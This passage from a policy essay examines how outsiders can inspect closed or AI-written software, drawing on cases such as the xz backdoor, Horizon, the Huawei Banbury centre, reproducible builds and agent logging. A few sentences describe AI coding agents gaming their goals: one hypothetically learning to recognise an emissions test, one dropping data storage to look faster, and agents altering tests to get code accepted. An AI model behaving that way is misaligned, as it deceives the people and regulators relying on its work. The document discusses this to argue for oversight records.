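Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants. The function probably came from a rewrite of FST, as defence lawyers suspected. In a sworn statement, a technical leader at the laboratory said that staff had found a mathematical problem in 2011, taken FST offline and rewritten parts of it. They did not tell the state's oversight commission or repeat the full validation study. The laboratory continued to defend FST and regarded Adams's criticisms as cosmetic.

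### A breath test in New Jersey

Reading the code can also largely clear a program. Twenty people charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing device. A retired judge heard four months of testimony and found the device reliable. The state's supreme court then allowed the defendants to have an independent software firm examine its source code.

The examination found a fault, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) describes. When a driver's first two breath samples disagreed too much, the device took a third and could then report the wrong final alcohol level. The separate measurements on the printout were correct, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the result in every pending case with three samples. The experts found few other errors, and the court held that the device was reliable, subject to conditions.

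A tester could have caught the fault by giving three samples and checking the final figure by hand. Apparently nobody did this before experts read the code and learned which case to check.

The court's approval covered only that model. When New Jersey introduced a successor, defendants challenged it too. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's order in *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2025) ended that litigation in December 2025, almost three years after it reached the court.

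### The Post Office's accounts

In Britain, the most useful evidence came from records of errors. Fujitsu's Horizon system kept the accounts of post office branches. From 1999 it showed shortfalls that many of the subpostmasters who ran the branches could not explain. The Post Office treated the figures as proof that money was missing and prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters had little chance of obtaining any.

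Some 550 claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The experts worked largely from Fujitsu's internal records, including a log of known errors that the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The source code might show that such changes were possible, but only logs could show whether someone had altered a particular account.

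One fault came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over five years. A test might have reproduced the fault once someone knew which steps caused it, but it could not have identified the other affected branches.

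### Public code that nobody read closely

A backdoor in released versions of xz Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, went unreported for about five weeks in early 2024, even though anyone could read the code. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz.

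Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in what looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the packaged releases, not in the online repository that a reader would normally check, so the case is only partly a failure to read public code. Once Freund was suspicious, he could investigate without asking anyone's permission because the code was open. A customer who noticed a half-second delay in a closed product would probably have had to persuade the vendor to investigate.

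Hoepman and Jacobs describe an earlier attempt, in November 2003, to add a backdoor disguised as error checking to Linux. Developers caught that one quickly because the change appeared in a copy of the source without a matching record in the main version.

Honest mistakes in public code have lasted far longer. Heartbleed was in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. Shellshock, a flaw in a command program found on most Linux systems, lasted about 25 years, and the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found lasted 27. By contrast, the experts in New York and New Jersey were working for a client and had a specific question to answer about a limited program. They found important faults in code that few outsiders had seen.

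### Detection and explanation

| Case | What outsiders obtained | What first raised suspicion | Could testing alone have found the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold, 2003 | Leaked source | Nothing specific; the leak gave researchers their chance | The forged cards, yes; the poor development practices, no |
| California, 2007 | Source and machines, through a state review | Earlier research | Many of the attacks, but probably not the threat to ballot secrecy |
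| Volkswagen | Binaries | Road tests | Yes, but not the standard laboratory test |
| FST | Source, by court order | A rebuilt program gave different answers | The discrepancy, but not its cause |
| Alcotest | Source, by court order | Defendants' general challenge | Probably, with three samples and a hand calculation |
| Horizon | Error logs and other records, through litigation | Unexplained shortfalls | Some faults, but not which branches they had affected |
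| xz | Public source and releases | Slow logins | The delay, but not the backdoor behind it |

In the Volkswagen, FST, Horizon and xz cases, people first noticed a problem from how the software behaved. A regulator that can run its own varied tests will therefore catch many problems without source code. But Volkswagen and the Post Office both disputed what the behaviour meant, the Post Office for years. A log entry that describes the fault, or a function that drops evidence, is much harder to explain away.

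Watching how a system behaves can't reveal a fault that has not yet had any effect. The 16 Diebold bugs would have had no effect until someone tampered with a memory card, perhaps on election day. To find such faults, someone has to examine the source or binary, or attack the system as an intruder would.

The seven cases also probably make detection look easier than it is. They are known because somebody noticed a problem or obtained the code. A closed program that has treated people unfairly for years but whose results look plausible won't appear in such a list.

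### When no person wrote the code

In several of these disputes, investigators could question people who had worked on the program, and courts have sometimes treated this as a substitute for access to the code. John Wakefield, on trial for murder in New York, asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program that had strongly linked him to the crime scene. The trial judge refused, partly because Wakefield could cross-examine Mark Perlin, who had developed the program. The jury convicted Wakefield, and the New York Court of Appeals upheld the refusal in *People v Wakefield* (2022).

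That reasoning wouldn't work for a program whose code no person had written or read. The head of the company could describe the specification and the tests but not how the program reached its answer. A court that wanted to protect the defendant's right to challenge the evidence would have a stronger reason to order disclosure of the source code. The lower appeal court in Wakefield's case had decided that TrueAllele's source code was not a "declarant", the legal term for whoever makes a statement. But it did not decide whether an artificial intelligence system could ever be one, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2019).

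Losing the author as a witness may matter less than it seems. For years, analysts from New York's crime laboratory testified about FST's results but couldn't explain how the program had reached them, and the laboratory's account of the program's method turned out to be incomplete. Human authors forget, misunderstand their own programs and have reputations to protect. A court may learn more from the code, the version history and a competent expert than from a confident developer alone.

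Evidence of intent from the code's author is harder to replace. Comments in Diebold's code showed that its programmers knew about some of the problems. In AI-written code, the model usually writes the comments too, so they may only repeat what the code was supposed to do. Even a defeat device would be weaker evidence of fraud than it was against Volkswagen. If a carmaker told an AI agent to revise the engine software until it passed the emissions test, the agent might find that the easiest way was to recognise the test, just as another coding agent made a database faster by no longer storing the data. This could happen without anyone at the company asking for it or knowing about it.

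An investigator would then need the agent's instructions and the logs of its work. An instruction to pass the test "by any means" would be much worse for the company than one to reduce emissions on the road. The logs might also show that the agent had reported the trick in a summary that an engineer approved without reading. The company would have deceived the regulator either way, but a court might treat recklessness differently from fraud.

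Policymakers have begun to reconsider how courts treat evidence from software. In January 2025 Britain's Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption that had helped the Post Office to prosecute subpostmasters. In August 2025 a committee of the US federal courts published a draft rule, Rule 707, that would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. Both initiatives concern whether a program's output is reliable, not who wrote the code. Under the draft rule, a party could probably rely on good validation studies without producing the source code or anyone who had read it. FST shows the danger, because the laboratory changed the program after validating it.

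Investigators can give the model that wrote the code the same instructions many times and vary one detail, which they can't do with a human programmer. The UK's AI Security Institute did something similar when it replayed the scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. If the model produced the fee-based waiting list in 90 of 100 attempts, even though the instructions never mentioned fees, the dental manager could reasonably say that the idea had come from the model. The repeated runs would show only what the model tends to do, not what happened when it wrote the program, and they would be impossible if the provider had withdrawn that model.

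## How can outsiders inspect code that is not published?

A developer can let an escrow agent hold unpublished source code, a government laboratory read it, or a court's expert search it. Such arrangements have uncovered serious faults, but many start only after something has gone wrong, and few let inspectors tell the public what they found. Even a well-staffed laboratory may be unable to show that customers run the same code it read.

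### Source escrow

Suppose a company sells the dental program to three hundred practices, which install it on their own computers. The practices may worry that the company will go out of business and leave them with a program nobody can repair. Under source escrow, the company deposits its source code with a third party, the escrow agent, who gives it to the practices if agreed events happen. Escode's *Your software escrow verification questions answered*, a page from a firm that sells escrow services, mentions bankruptcy and failure to support the program as examples of these events.

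The company and its customers agree on what goes into the deposit. EscrowTech, another vendor, says in *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow* that the deposit contains at least the source code and sometimes documentation, build instructions and software tools. Without these extras, a programmer new to the program may be unable to get it running, even with all its code.

Customers can pay the agent to check the deposit. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* describes a basic check for $295, in which a technician lists each file's name, size, type and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The list helps to show whether anyone has altered the files since, but they may have been the wrong files from the start. In a more expensive check, an engineer examines the documentation, the code and the components from other companies, then reports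 what seems to be missing. The most thorough test is to rebuild the working program from the deposit. This tests whether the deposit is complete, not whether the program is secure, so an agent could rebuild the dental program perfectly and the copy would lack the same security check as the original.

Many escrow deposits are incomplete. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76% of deposits sent to the company for analysis were incomplete. The figure is undated, Iron Mountain was selling the analysis, and customers may have paid for it mainly when they had doubts. Even if the true share were half as high, more than a third of deposits would be incomplete.

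It can be hard to put a program's complete source code in escrow when parts of it belong to other companies. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* gives the example of a word processor with another company's spell checker, whose source code the developer may not have or may have no right to deposit. Diebold had this problem in 2005, when North Carolina required makers of voting machines to put all their software in escrow, including other companies' parts. Diebold said it could not supply code such as Microsoft's Windows, failed to get court protection and withdrew from the state.

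Deposits also go out of date. EscrowTech describes quarterly updates as typical, so the escrow agent's copy is about six and a half weeks old on average. That is good enough for a program that changes twice a year, but a team whose AI agents rewrite code every day may have replaced much of the program in that time.

Escrow suits hosted services less well. If the dental company ran the program on its own machines, the practices would need the patients' records, the database settings and somewhere to run the service, as well as the code. Escrow firms sell packages that include access to the running service, but there is little public evidence of how well these work when a provider fails. A deposit of code alone may also not reveal a fault elsewhere in the system. Moltbook's fault, for example, was a set of rules missing from its database.

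AI may make escrow more useful to customers, because a practice that receives thousands of lines of unfamiliar code can ask an AI system to explain and repair them. Escrow helps much less with oversight. Patients are not parties to the agreement, and suspecting that the waiting list favours the privately insured would not normally be grounds for releasing the code. The practices can't read the code either while the company stays in business and supports the program.

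The parties could agree on broader terms, such as letting a regulator demand the code or letting a reviewer examine each deposit as it arrives. Dated deposits of New York's DNA program would have let an investigator compare the versions from before and after its rewrite.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The most informative example of controlled inspection comes from telephone networks. In November 2010 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risks of using Huawei's products in national networks. Staff at the centre received source code and equipment from Huawei and searched them for weaknesses.

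Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the staff examined. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an Oversight Board, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre every year. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, despite the pandemic.

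The board's 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, though it did not attribute them to the Chinese state (Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019)). The 2020 report disclosed a vulnerability "of national significance", according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. Huawei had failed to follow its own secure coding rules, but the flaw was gone before anyone exploited it.

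Huawei replied in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that such findings showed the arrangement was working properly. They are reasonable evidence that the arrangement finds faults, but weaker evidence that it gets a company to stop making them.

### Was it the same code?

The centre's staff read source code, but telephone companies install binaries. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains that this worried the board because it could not properly verify that Huawei's equipment ran the source code Huawei had supplied. In principle, Huawei could have shown the inspectors a clean version and shipped one with a backdoor. The same hardware might also run different versions in different parts of a network, so a repair might reach only some machines.

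The NCSC wanted the centre to be able to build a binary from the source code it held and routinely show that this binary matched the one in British networks (Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*). That requires a reproducible build, which gives an identical binary each time. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied source code for eight product builds, and inspectors could link that code to the shipped product. Huawei promised to do the same for every official release sold to British carriers from December 2020.

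The inspectors were skilled, had years to do the work and could call on an intelligence agency, yet for much of that time they had no routine way to check that the code they had read was the code that was running. This is the most worrying lesson for anyone who relies on private inspection, because a security firm that spends a week on the dental program is unlikely to do better unless the vendor has prepared for the inspection.

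### Faults repaired, habits unchanged

In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre had reported, including critical ones in equipment for home and office connections, where it rewrote some of the code. Many of its circuit boards also used another supplier's old operating system, which was going out of support. By the end of 2019, 17% of the affected boards had been dealt with. Huawei and the telephone companies dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to do.

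But the 2021 report found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software over the year. In 2020, the board wrote that it had seen nothing to give it confidence in the company's plan to fix the underlying causes (Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*). The board advised the government and could not order Huawei to write better code. Huawei presumably cooperated mainly because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain.

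That incentive weakened in July 2020. After the United States tightened its sanctions, the NCSC doubted it could still give sufficient assurance about some products and told operators to stop buying them. The government decided that Huawei equipment had to be removed from British 5G networks by 2027.

The centre also needed to stay independent, so each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether it could operate without interference from Huawei's headquarters. They concluded that the controls had worked in 2020, but Huawei was late renewing the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money, staff and purchasing. Six of the nine hardware requests that year were fulfilled late. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products, and the HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that this must not happen. None of these problems stopped the work, but a developer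 could use any of them to obstruct inspectors.

### Auditing the process

Inspecting a company's procedures takes much less work than reading its code. In April 2025 auditors spent eight days at Huawei in Shenzhen examining how it develops mobile network products. atsec's *NESAS audit summary* (2025), published by the mobile industry body GSMA, lists requirements such as source code review, an automated build process and security testing, each with a tick.

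A tick for source code review means that Huawei's review process met the standard. It doesn't mean that the auditors searched the code for flaws, and a telephone company can't tell from the tick how many faults Huawei's reviewers miss. The Oversight Board's report was more useful because it described what inspectors found in actual products.

AI-written code also makes such audits harder. StrongDM's rules forbid people to review code, so an auditor would have to decide whether review by an AI system meets the audit's requirement for code review. If it does, the auditor needs evidence of how many faults the AI reviewer catches.

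### Windows, voting machines and slot machines

Microsoft has let governments read the source code of Windows and other products since 2003, through its Government Security Program. Experts from a participating government can look for backdoors before its ministries install the software. However, Microsoft decides which governments may join and what they may see, participants must keep the code confidential, and the public learns little about what they find. After two decades of this access, AI agents still found many more flaws in Windows in 2026. Governments may have found other flaws without disclosing them, including some they preferred to exploit.

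In American elections, laboratories test voting systems before officials approve them, and the vendor pays the laboratory. In the summer of 2006, the federal Election Assistance Commission temporarily barred one laboratory, Ciber, from approving new systems because Ciber could not document that it had carried out all the required tests. Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, but the public did not learn of the ban until January 2007. By contrast, California commissioned its 2007 review of voting systems itself and published the main findings.

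Gambling regulators have long had to check that slot machines run the approved code, because a small change to a machine can be worth a lot of money. A laboratory typically examines the program before approval. Inspectors can then compare the fingerprint of the program in a casino's machine with that of the approved version.

Inspectors can abuse their position. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, an engineer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, altered the equipment that the board's inspectors used to check slot machines so that it installed a cheat in the machines they tested. He also used his knowledge of a keno game's program to predict the winning numbers. The authorities caught him in 1995 after an accomplice tried to collect $100,000 in Atlantic City.

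### Courts

A court can order a developer to show code that it wouldn't show willingly. In American patent disputes, the owner commonly puts the source code on a computer without an internet connection, where the other side's experts can read it and print limited extracts. This protects the code fairly well, but it is slow and expensive, and a judge may decide that the code isn't needed, as happened with TrueAllele.

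Court orders can also keep what inspectors discover from the people it affects, as the judge's order at first did with New York's DNA program. New Jersey's supreme court avoided this by describing the breath test's fault in its judgment.

### European powers over AI systems

The European Union's AI Act lets national authorities access the source code of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, without waiting for a lawsuit. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority can get the code only if it needs it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and has exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient. It must also keep the code confidential.

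This order of steps works better for a case like Volkswagen's than for one like Diebold's, with its 16 hidden bugs. There, the authority would have had to argue that clean test results were not enough.

The authorities' power to inspect code will have little effect before the end of 2027, because the EU has postponed the requirements they would be checking. Under the amending law (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. High-risk systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

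The European Commission's AI Office directly supervises some AI systems, including those in the largest online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model (European Commission's *Article 75*). People can complain to the office about these systems, and it handles complaints confidentially, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

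artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lists what the office may then do. It can request a high-risk system's source code informally, in which case the company may refuse but must not mislead, or demand it by a binding decision backed by fines. It can enter premises, copy records, question staff and bring in outside experts. It can also order a company to keep data and documents, which might stop a company from deleting the logs of its AI agents. If the office finds a breach, it can order the company to comply and must publish the main content of its decision.

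The Commission has had separate powers over the most advanced AI models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request source code when it evaluates a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may also get the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

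But none of this is likely to apply to the dental program, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A program that looks up appointments or sorts a waiting list by fee follows fixed rules, even if an AI system wrote them. European regulators may therefore find it easier to inspect the model that wrote a program than the program itself.

### European powers over ordinary software

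The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary software products, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Article 53 of the Act, also on EUR-Lex, gives authorities access to the "data", including internal documentation, that they need to assess a product's design, development and handling of vulnerabilities. The article doesn't mention source code. The term "data" is broad enough that it probably includes it, but a manufacturer could dispute this.

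Authorities can require the manufacturer to correct, withdraw from the market or recall a product that breaks the rules. They can also require action on a product that complies if it poses a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's health or certain other public interests. An older EU regulation on product checks also lets authorities buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. An authority could therefore examine a shipped binary without asking the manufacturer, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's firmware.

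Manufacturers already have to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but the right of access to data does not start until 11 December 2027 (Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*). Products that reach the market before then are generally exempt from the Act's other duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. A dental program on sale to practices in 2028 would be covered. A practice that commissioned its own program and runs it as a website is probably outside the Act because it isn't selling a product.

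### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Independence of the reader | What the reader sees | When | What the public may learn | Power to compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source escrow | The agent has a contract with the developer | The deposit, which may be incomplete or old | After insolvency or another agreed event | Usually nothing | None, but customers can repair their own copy |
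| Huawei centre | Huawei owned it, but the NCSC chose the products | Source and equipment | Continuously from 2010 | The Oversight Board's annual findings | None directly |
| Microsoft's programme | Governments use their own experts, on Microsoft's terms | The source that Microsoft agrees to show | By agreement | Little | None, except as a large customer |
| Testing of voting and gambling machines | Varies; the vendor often pays | The system submitted for approval | Mainly before use | Varies | Officials can refuse or withdraw approval |
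| Court order | Each side's experts, under the judge's control | Code that matters to the case | During a dispute | Often only the judgment | Limited to the case |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A public authority | Data and documents, then source if other checks fall short | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The AI Office's decisions, without confidential material | Yes, with fines |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A public authority | Data and internal documents, probably including source | From December 2027 | Limited by confidentiality | Yes, including recall |

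The arrangements that give outsiders the most power to require repairs mostly cover regulated systems or products on sale. A small hosted service could easily fall outside all of them unless a customer insists on an inspection or someone takes its owner to court.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and who may publish

Who controls a private inspection seems to matter more than who pays for it. Sceptics argue that private inspection does little for the public if the developer pays the reviewer or can stop them from publishing, and Ciber's record supports them. But Huawei paid for the centre in Banbury, and the centre's findings damaged Huawei's reputation for years. The NCSC chose what the centre examined, the Oversight Board wrote the public report, and Huawei could not switch to a more lenient laboratory.

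Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing the worst fault in the dental program. If the vendor hires one reviewer and must publish the result, a clean report is fairly good evidence. If it can hire three and publish whichever report it likes, the chance of getting at least one clean report rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657). Patients who saw only that report would not know the other two existed.

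A developer can pay for an inspection without choosing the inspector. Some high-risk systems under the AI Office need an outside assessment before sale. The European Commission assigns this work to an approved body and can withdraw the assignment, but the developer pays. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, it checks whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months.

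Defenders of secrecy reply that letting more people read the code recreates the danger that hiding it was meant to avoid. Harris shows that even an official inspector may misuse what he knows. The risk also grows with the number of readers. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking the code in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year would be about 33% with a team of 40 reviewers and about 95% if all three hundred dental practices had the code.

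The risk of a leak is a good reason not to show the code to every customer, but a weak reason not to show it to a single reviewer who works for all of them. A leak would also matter less for installed software than for a hosted service, because keeping installed software's code secret delays AI attackers only briefly. The reviewer should be careful about sending the code to an outside company's AI model, because that would create another copy that could leak.

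A reviewer can publish findings without publishing code. The Oversight Board's 2021 report needed no confidential annex, and it publicly identified the kinds of fault Huawei had repaired and the problems that remained. One reviewer for the three hundred practices could publish similar findings once the practices had installed the vendor's patch. Patients would learn that one patient had been able to open another's appointments until March, and attackers who read the findings could no longer use that fault.

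## What records make an inspection of AI-written software meaningful?

A vendor could show inspectors one version of a program and give its customers another. The staff of the Huawei centre worked for years without a routine way to rule this out. Several kinds of record can now link the source code an inspector reads to the program that runs, but they don't show why the program does what it does. When no person wrote the code, inspectors have to learn this from records of the instructions given to the AI agents, the agents' work and the reviews.

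### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture why reading source code can't rule out a backdoor. He described two alterations to a compiler. The first would add a secret password to the binary whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program. The second would add both alterations to any new compiler it translated. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source. Someone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler would still add the password.

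David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this trick. The tester compiles the compiler's source twice, once with the suspect compiler and once with an unrelated one. The two resulting compilers should behave the same, though their files differ. Each then compiles the same source again, and the results should be identical. A difference suggests that one of the original compilers added something. The test works only if an untampered build gives the same result every time.

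### Rebuilding the program

Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical copy. Someone inspecting the dental vendor's program could build it from the source they had read and compare its hash with that of the binary on a practice's computer. A match is strong evidence that the binary came from that source, unless both builds used a compiler like Thompson's. Levsen also points out that making a build reproducible doesn't make insecure software secure.

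Inspectors also have to decide what counts as the source. Rebuilding xz from its released packages, instead of its online repository, could have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, shows that reproducible builds can work on a large scale. In May 2026, 97.2% of the packages for standard PC processors in its next release passed the reproducibility test, according to Levsen. A day later, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian had started blocking new packages that could not be reproduced and existing ones that were no longer reproducible. Developers can still ask for exceptions.

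Debian builds its packages on its own machines and records how it did so. Most programmers get ready-made components from registries that don't, because each component's maintainers build it wherever they like. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four such registries, using only public information. For npm, the main JavaScript registry, they finished rebuilding 51% of the packages that had no signed build record, and 53% of those rebuilds matched the published package, so about 27% of these npm packages were successfully reproduced. The best result was about 65%, for Rust's registry.

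These figures are generous because the researchers accepted differences in documentation and other content that doesn't run, and left out packages with no link to a public repository. However, a failed match is rarely a sign of tampering. One Python package differed because the original build had used version 3.2.3 of a tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6. Version differences like this one, files generated during release, and automatic edits to the source accounted for 61% of the causes the researchers identified.

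Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) summarises a study that tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had once reproduced. Only 83% could still be built, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so about 78% of the total could still be reproduced. Missing components caused 76% of the failed builds. A vendor that wants experts to be able to rebuild its program in five years therefore has to keep copies of the components as well as its own code.

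### Signed build records

Many projects rely on a signed record of the original build, known as provenance, because checking it takes less work than rebuilding the program. The machine that builds a program signs a statement of the source, build service and instructions it used. A customer can then reject a binary that came from an unexpected place. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for such records, with higher levels for better-protected build services.

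On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package files with genuine signatures under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes the attack. The attackers proposed a change to the project, and an automated check ran their code with the project's privileges. The code hid malicious files in a cache, a store of files that the release process reuses. When the next release began, these files copied a login token from the machine's memory, and the attackers used it to publish their packages. The packages' signed records named the correct repository and build service.

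The malicious TanStack packages had accurate provenance, because TanStack's own release process had run, but the provenance couldn't show that attackers had taken over that process. SLSA's third level would have blocked this attack by stopping one build from tampering with another's cache and keeping signing credentials out of a build's reach. npm's built-in provenance guarantees only the second level. An independent rebuild from clean source would also have exposed the malicious packages, because the rebuilt packages would not have matched the published ones. Even at the third level, provenance can't show that the source is harmless.

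Adoption is still limited. PyPI (2025), the main registry for Python, reported that 17% of that year's uploads included such a record. Solarin and colleagues found one for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. These figures are compatible because PyPI counted uploads rather than packages, and active projects upload more often and are probably more likely to sign their builds. Signed packages were much easier to rebuild, but mostly because the projects that sign them also have tidier release habits. Using the signed record to find the right source raised the share of matching packages by at most 3.6 percentage points.

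### Public logs of released binaries

A vendor could still sign a special version for one customer, perhaps with a backdoor. A public log that nobody can rewrite makes this much harder to hide. The vendor adds the hash of each official release to the log, and customers check that the hash of their copy is there.

Google promises a log entry for every production version of its own Android apps released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". Someone who stole the signing key could sign a fake app, but the app would be missing from the log unless the thief added it, which would expose it. In December 2025 Google logged a test package by mistake, and that entry has to stay in the log permanently.

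A log helps only if someone checks it. It contains hashes, not source code, so it can't show what a program does. But if the dental vendor logged its releases, the three hundred practices could confirm that they all had the version their reviewer had examined.

### Checking a hosted service

Customers of a hosted service have no binary to compare, but they can check the service through remote attestation. This uses a processor that can run a program in an area closed to the rest of the machine. *They don't care about this* (2026) describes the procedure. The processor hashes the program's code and data as it starts and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key built into the hardware. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a version the customer trusts.

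Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its devices. Willison (2024) quotes the company's promise that devices will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Outside researchers can examine the same software.

The method can also work when the code is secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes building the program inside a protected area, which then issues a signed certificate containing the hash of the source and the measurement of the resulting binary. A reviewer who has read the dental program's source under a confidentiality agreement could confirm that its hash matches the one on the certificate. A patient's browser could confirm that the running service has the certified measurement. The patient would then know, without seeing the code, that the reviewer had read the code that was running.

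Attested builds depend heavily on the hardware. *Kettle* (2026) notes that they save people the work of rebuilding the software but require trust in the chip and its maker, whereas reproducible builds require very little trust. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores replacing the trusted chip with a mathematical proof that a specific compiler produced the binary from specific source code.

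Trust in the chip may be misplaced. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays an account of TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system. Nobody can then rely on the attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the company that customers want to check may well have that access, because it runs the hosted service.

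Attestation also doesn't cover anything outside the protected area. Moltbook could have attested to its server program perfectly, and strangers could still have read its database.

### What AI authorship adds

If the dental program passes all these checks, the practices know what is running, but not why it sorts the waiting list by fee. An investigator needs the specification and the prompts to see what people asked for, and the agent's logs to see what the agent did in response. The logs should include the files it read, the commands it ran and any problem it reported.

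Anyone who wants to repeat the agent's task also needs the model's name and version. If a model turns out to make some mistake regularly, the same details help owners find other programs that may contain it.

Inspectors need the tests to see which cases the developer thought of, and the tests' history to see whether an agent changed or deleted any to get its code accepted. Review records should include the findings that the developer dismissed. AI reviewers miss enough faults that a clean review proves little, but a dismissed warning is good evidence that the developer had a chance to prevent any resulting harm. Approval records should name the person who accepted each change and state what they looked at.

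Keeping only the prompt would be much cheaper, but the prompt normally can't recreate the program. A compiler turns the same source into the same binary if its version, settings and environment stay the same. An AI model's output is usually partly random, and an agent's output also depends on files, web pages and test results that may have changed since. Even with a 99% chance of repeating each step exactly, an agent would repeat a 200-step job exactly only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model. The prompt helps show what the manager wanted, but inspectors still need the code and its history.

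### Proposals for recording AI authorship

Ordinary version history can show when a line changed but not whether a person or an AI system changed it, as the consultancy Thoughtworks notes in *Agent Trace* (2026). Thoughtworks also reports early interest in a draft standard of the same name from Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) specifies how to record which lines came from an AI system, with the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced them.

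Both the name and the link are optional. A valid record can contain little more than the time, the file and the fact that AI wrote lines 1 to 50. The draft also doesn't specify where to store the records. If the link leads to an AI company's server and the company deletes the conversation, an investigator who follows the link won't find it.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a much fuller record in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*. The digitally signed record holds the prompts, the model's replies, each tool the agent used and its output, the agent's reasoning where available, and the state of the code. They submitted the draft in February to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, but such drafts have no official standing.

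Their draft recommends keeping the records for at least 12 months, twice the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems. For a program that affects people's money or liberty, 12 months is too short. Fujitsu's records of duplicated cash transfers were useful because they went back five years. A better rule would be to keep the records for as long as anyone can challenge the program's decisions. Logs may contain personal data, though, so the developer would have to restrict who can read them.

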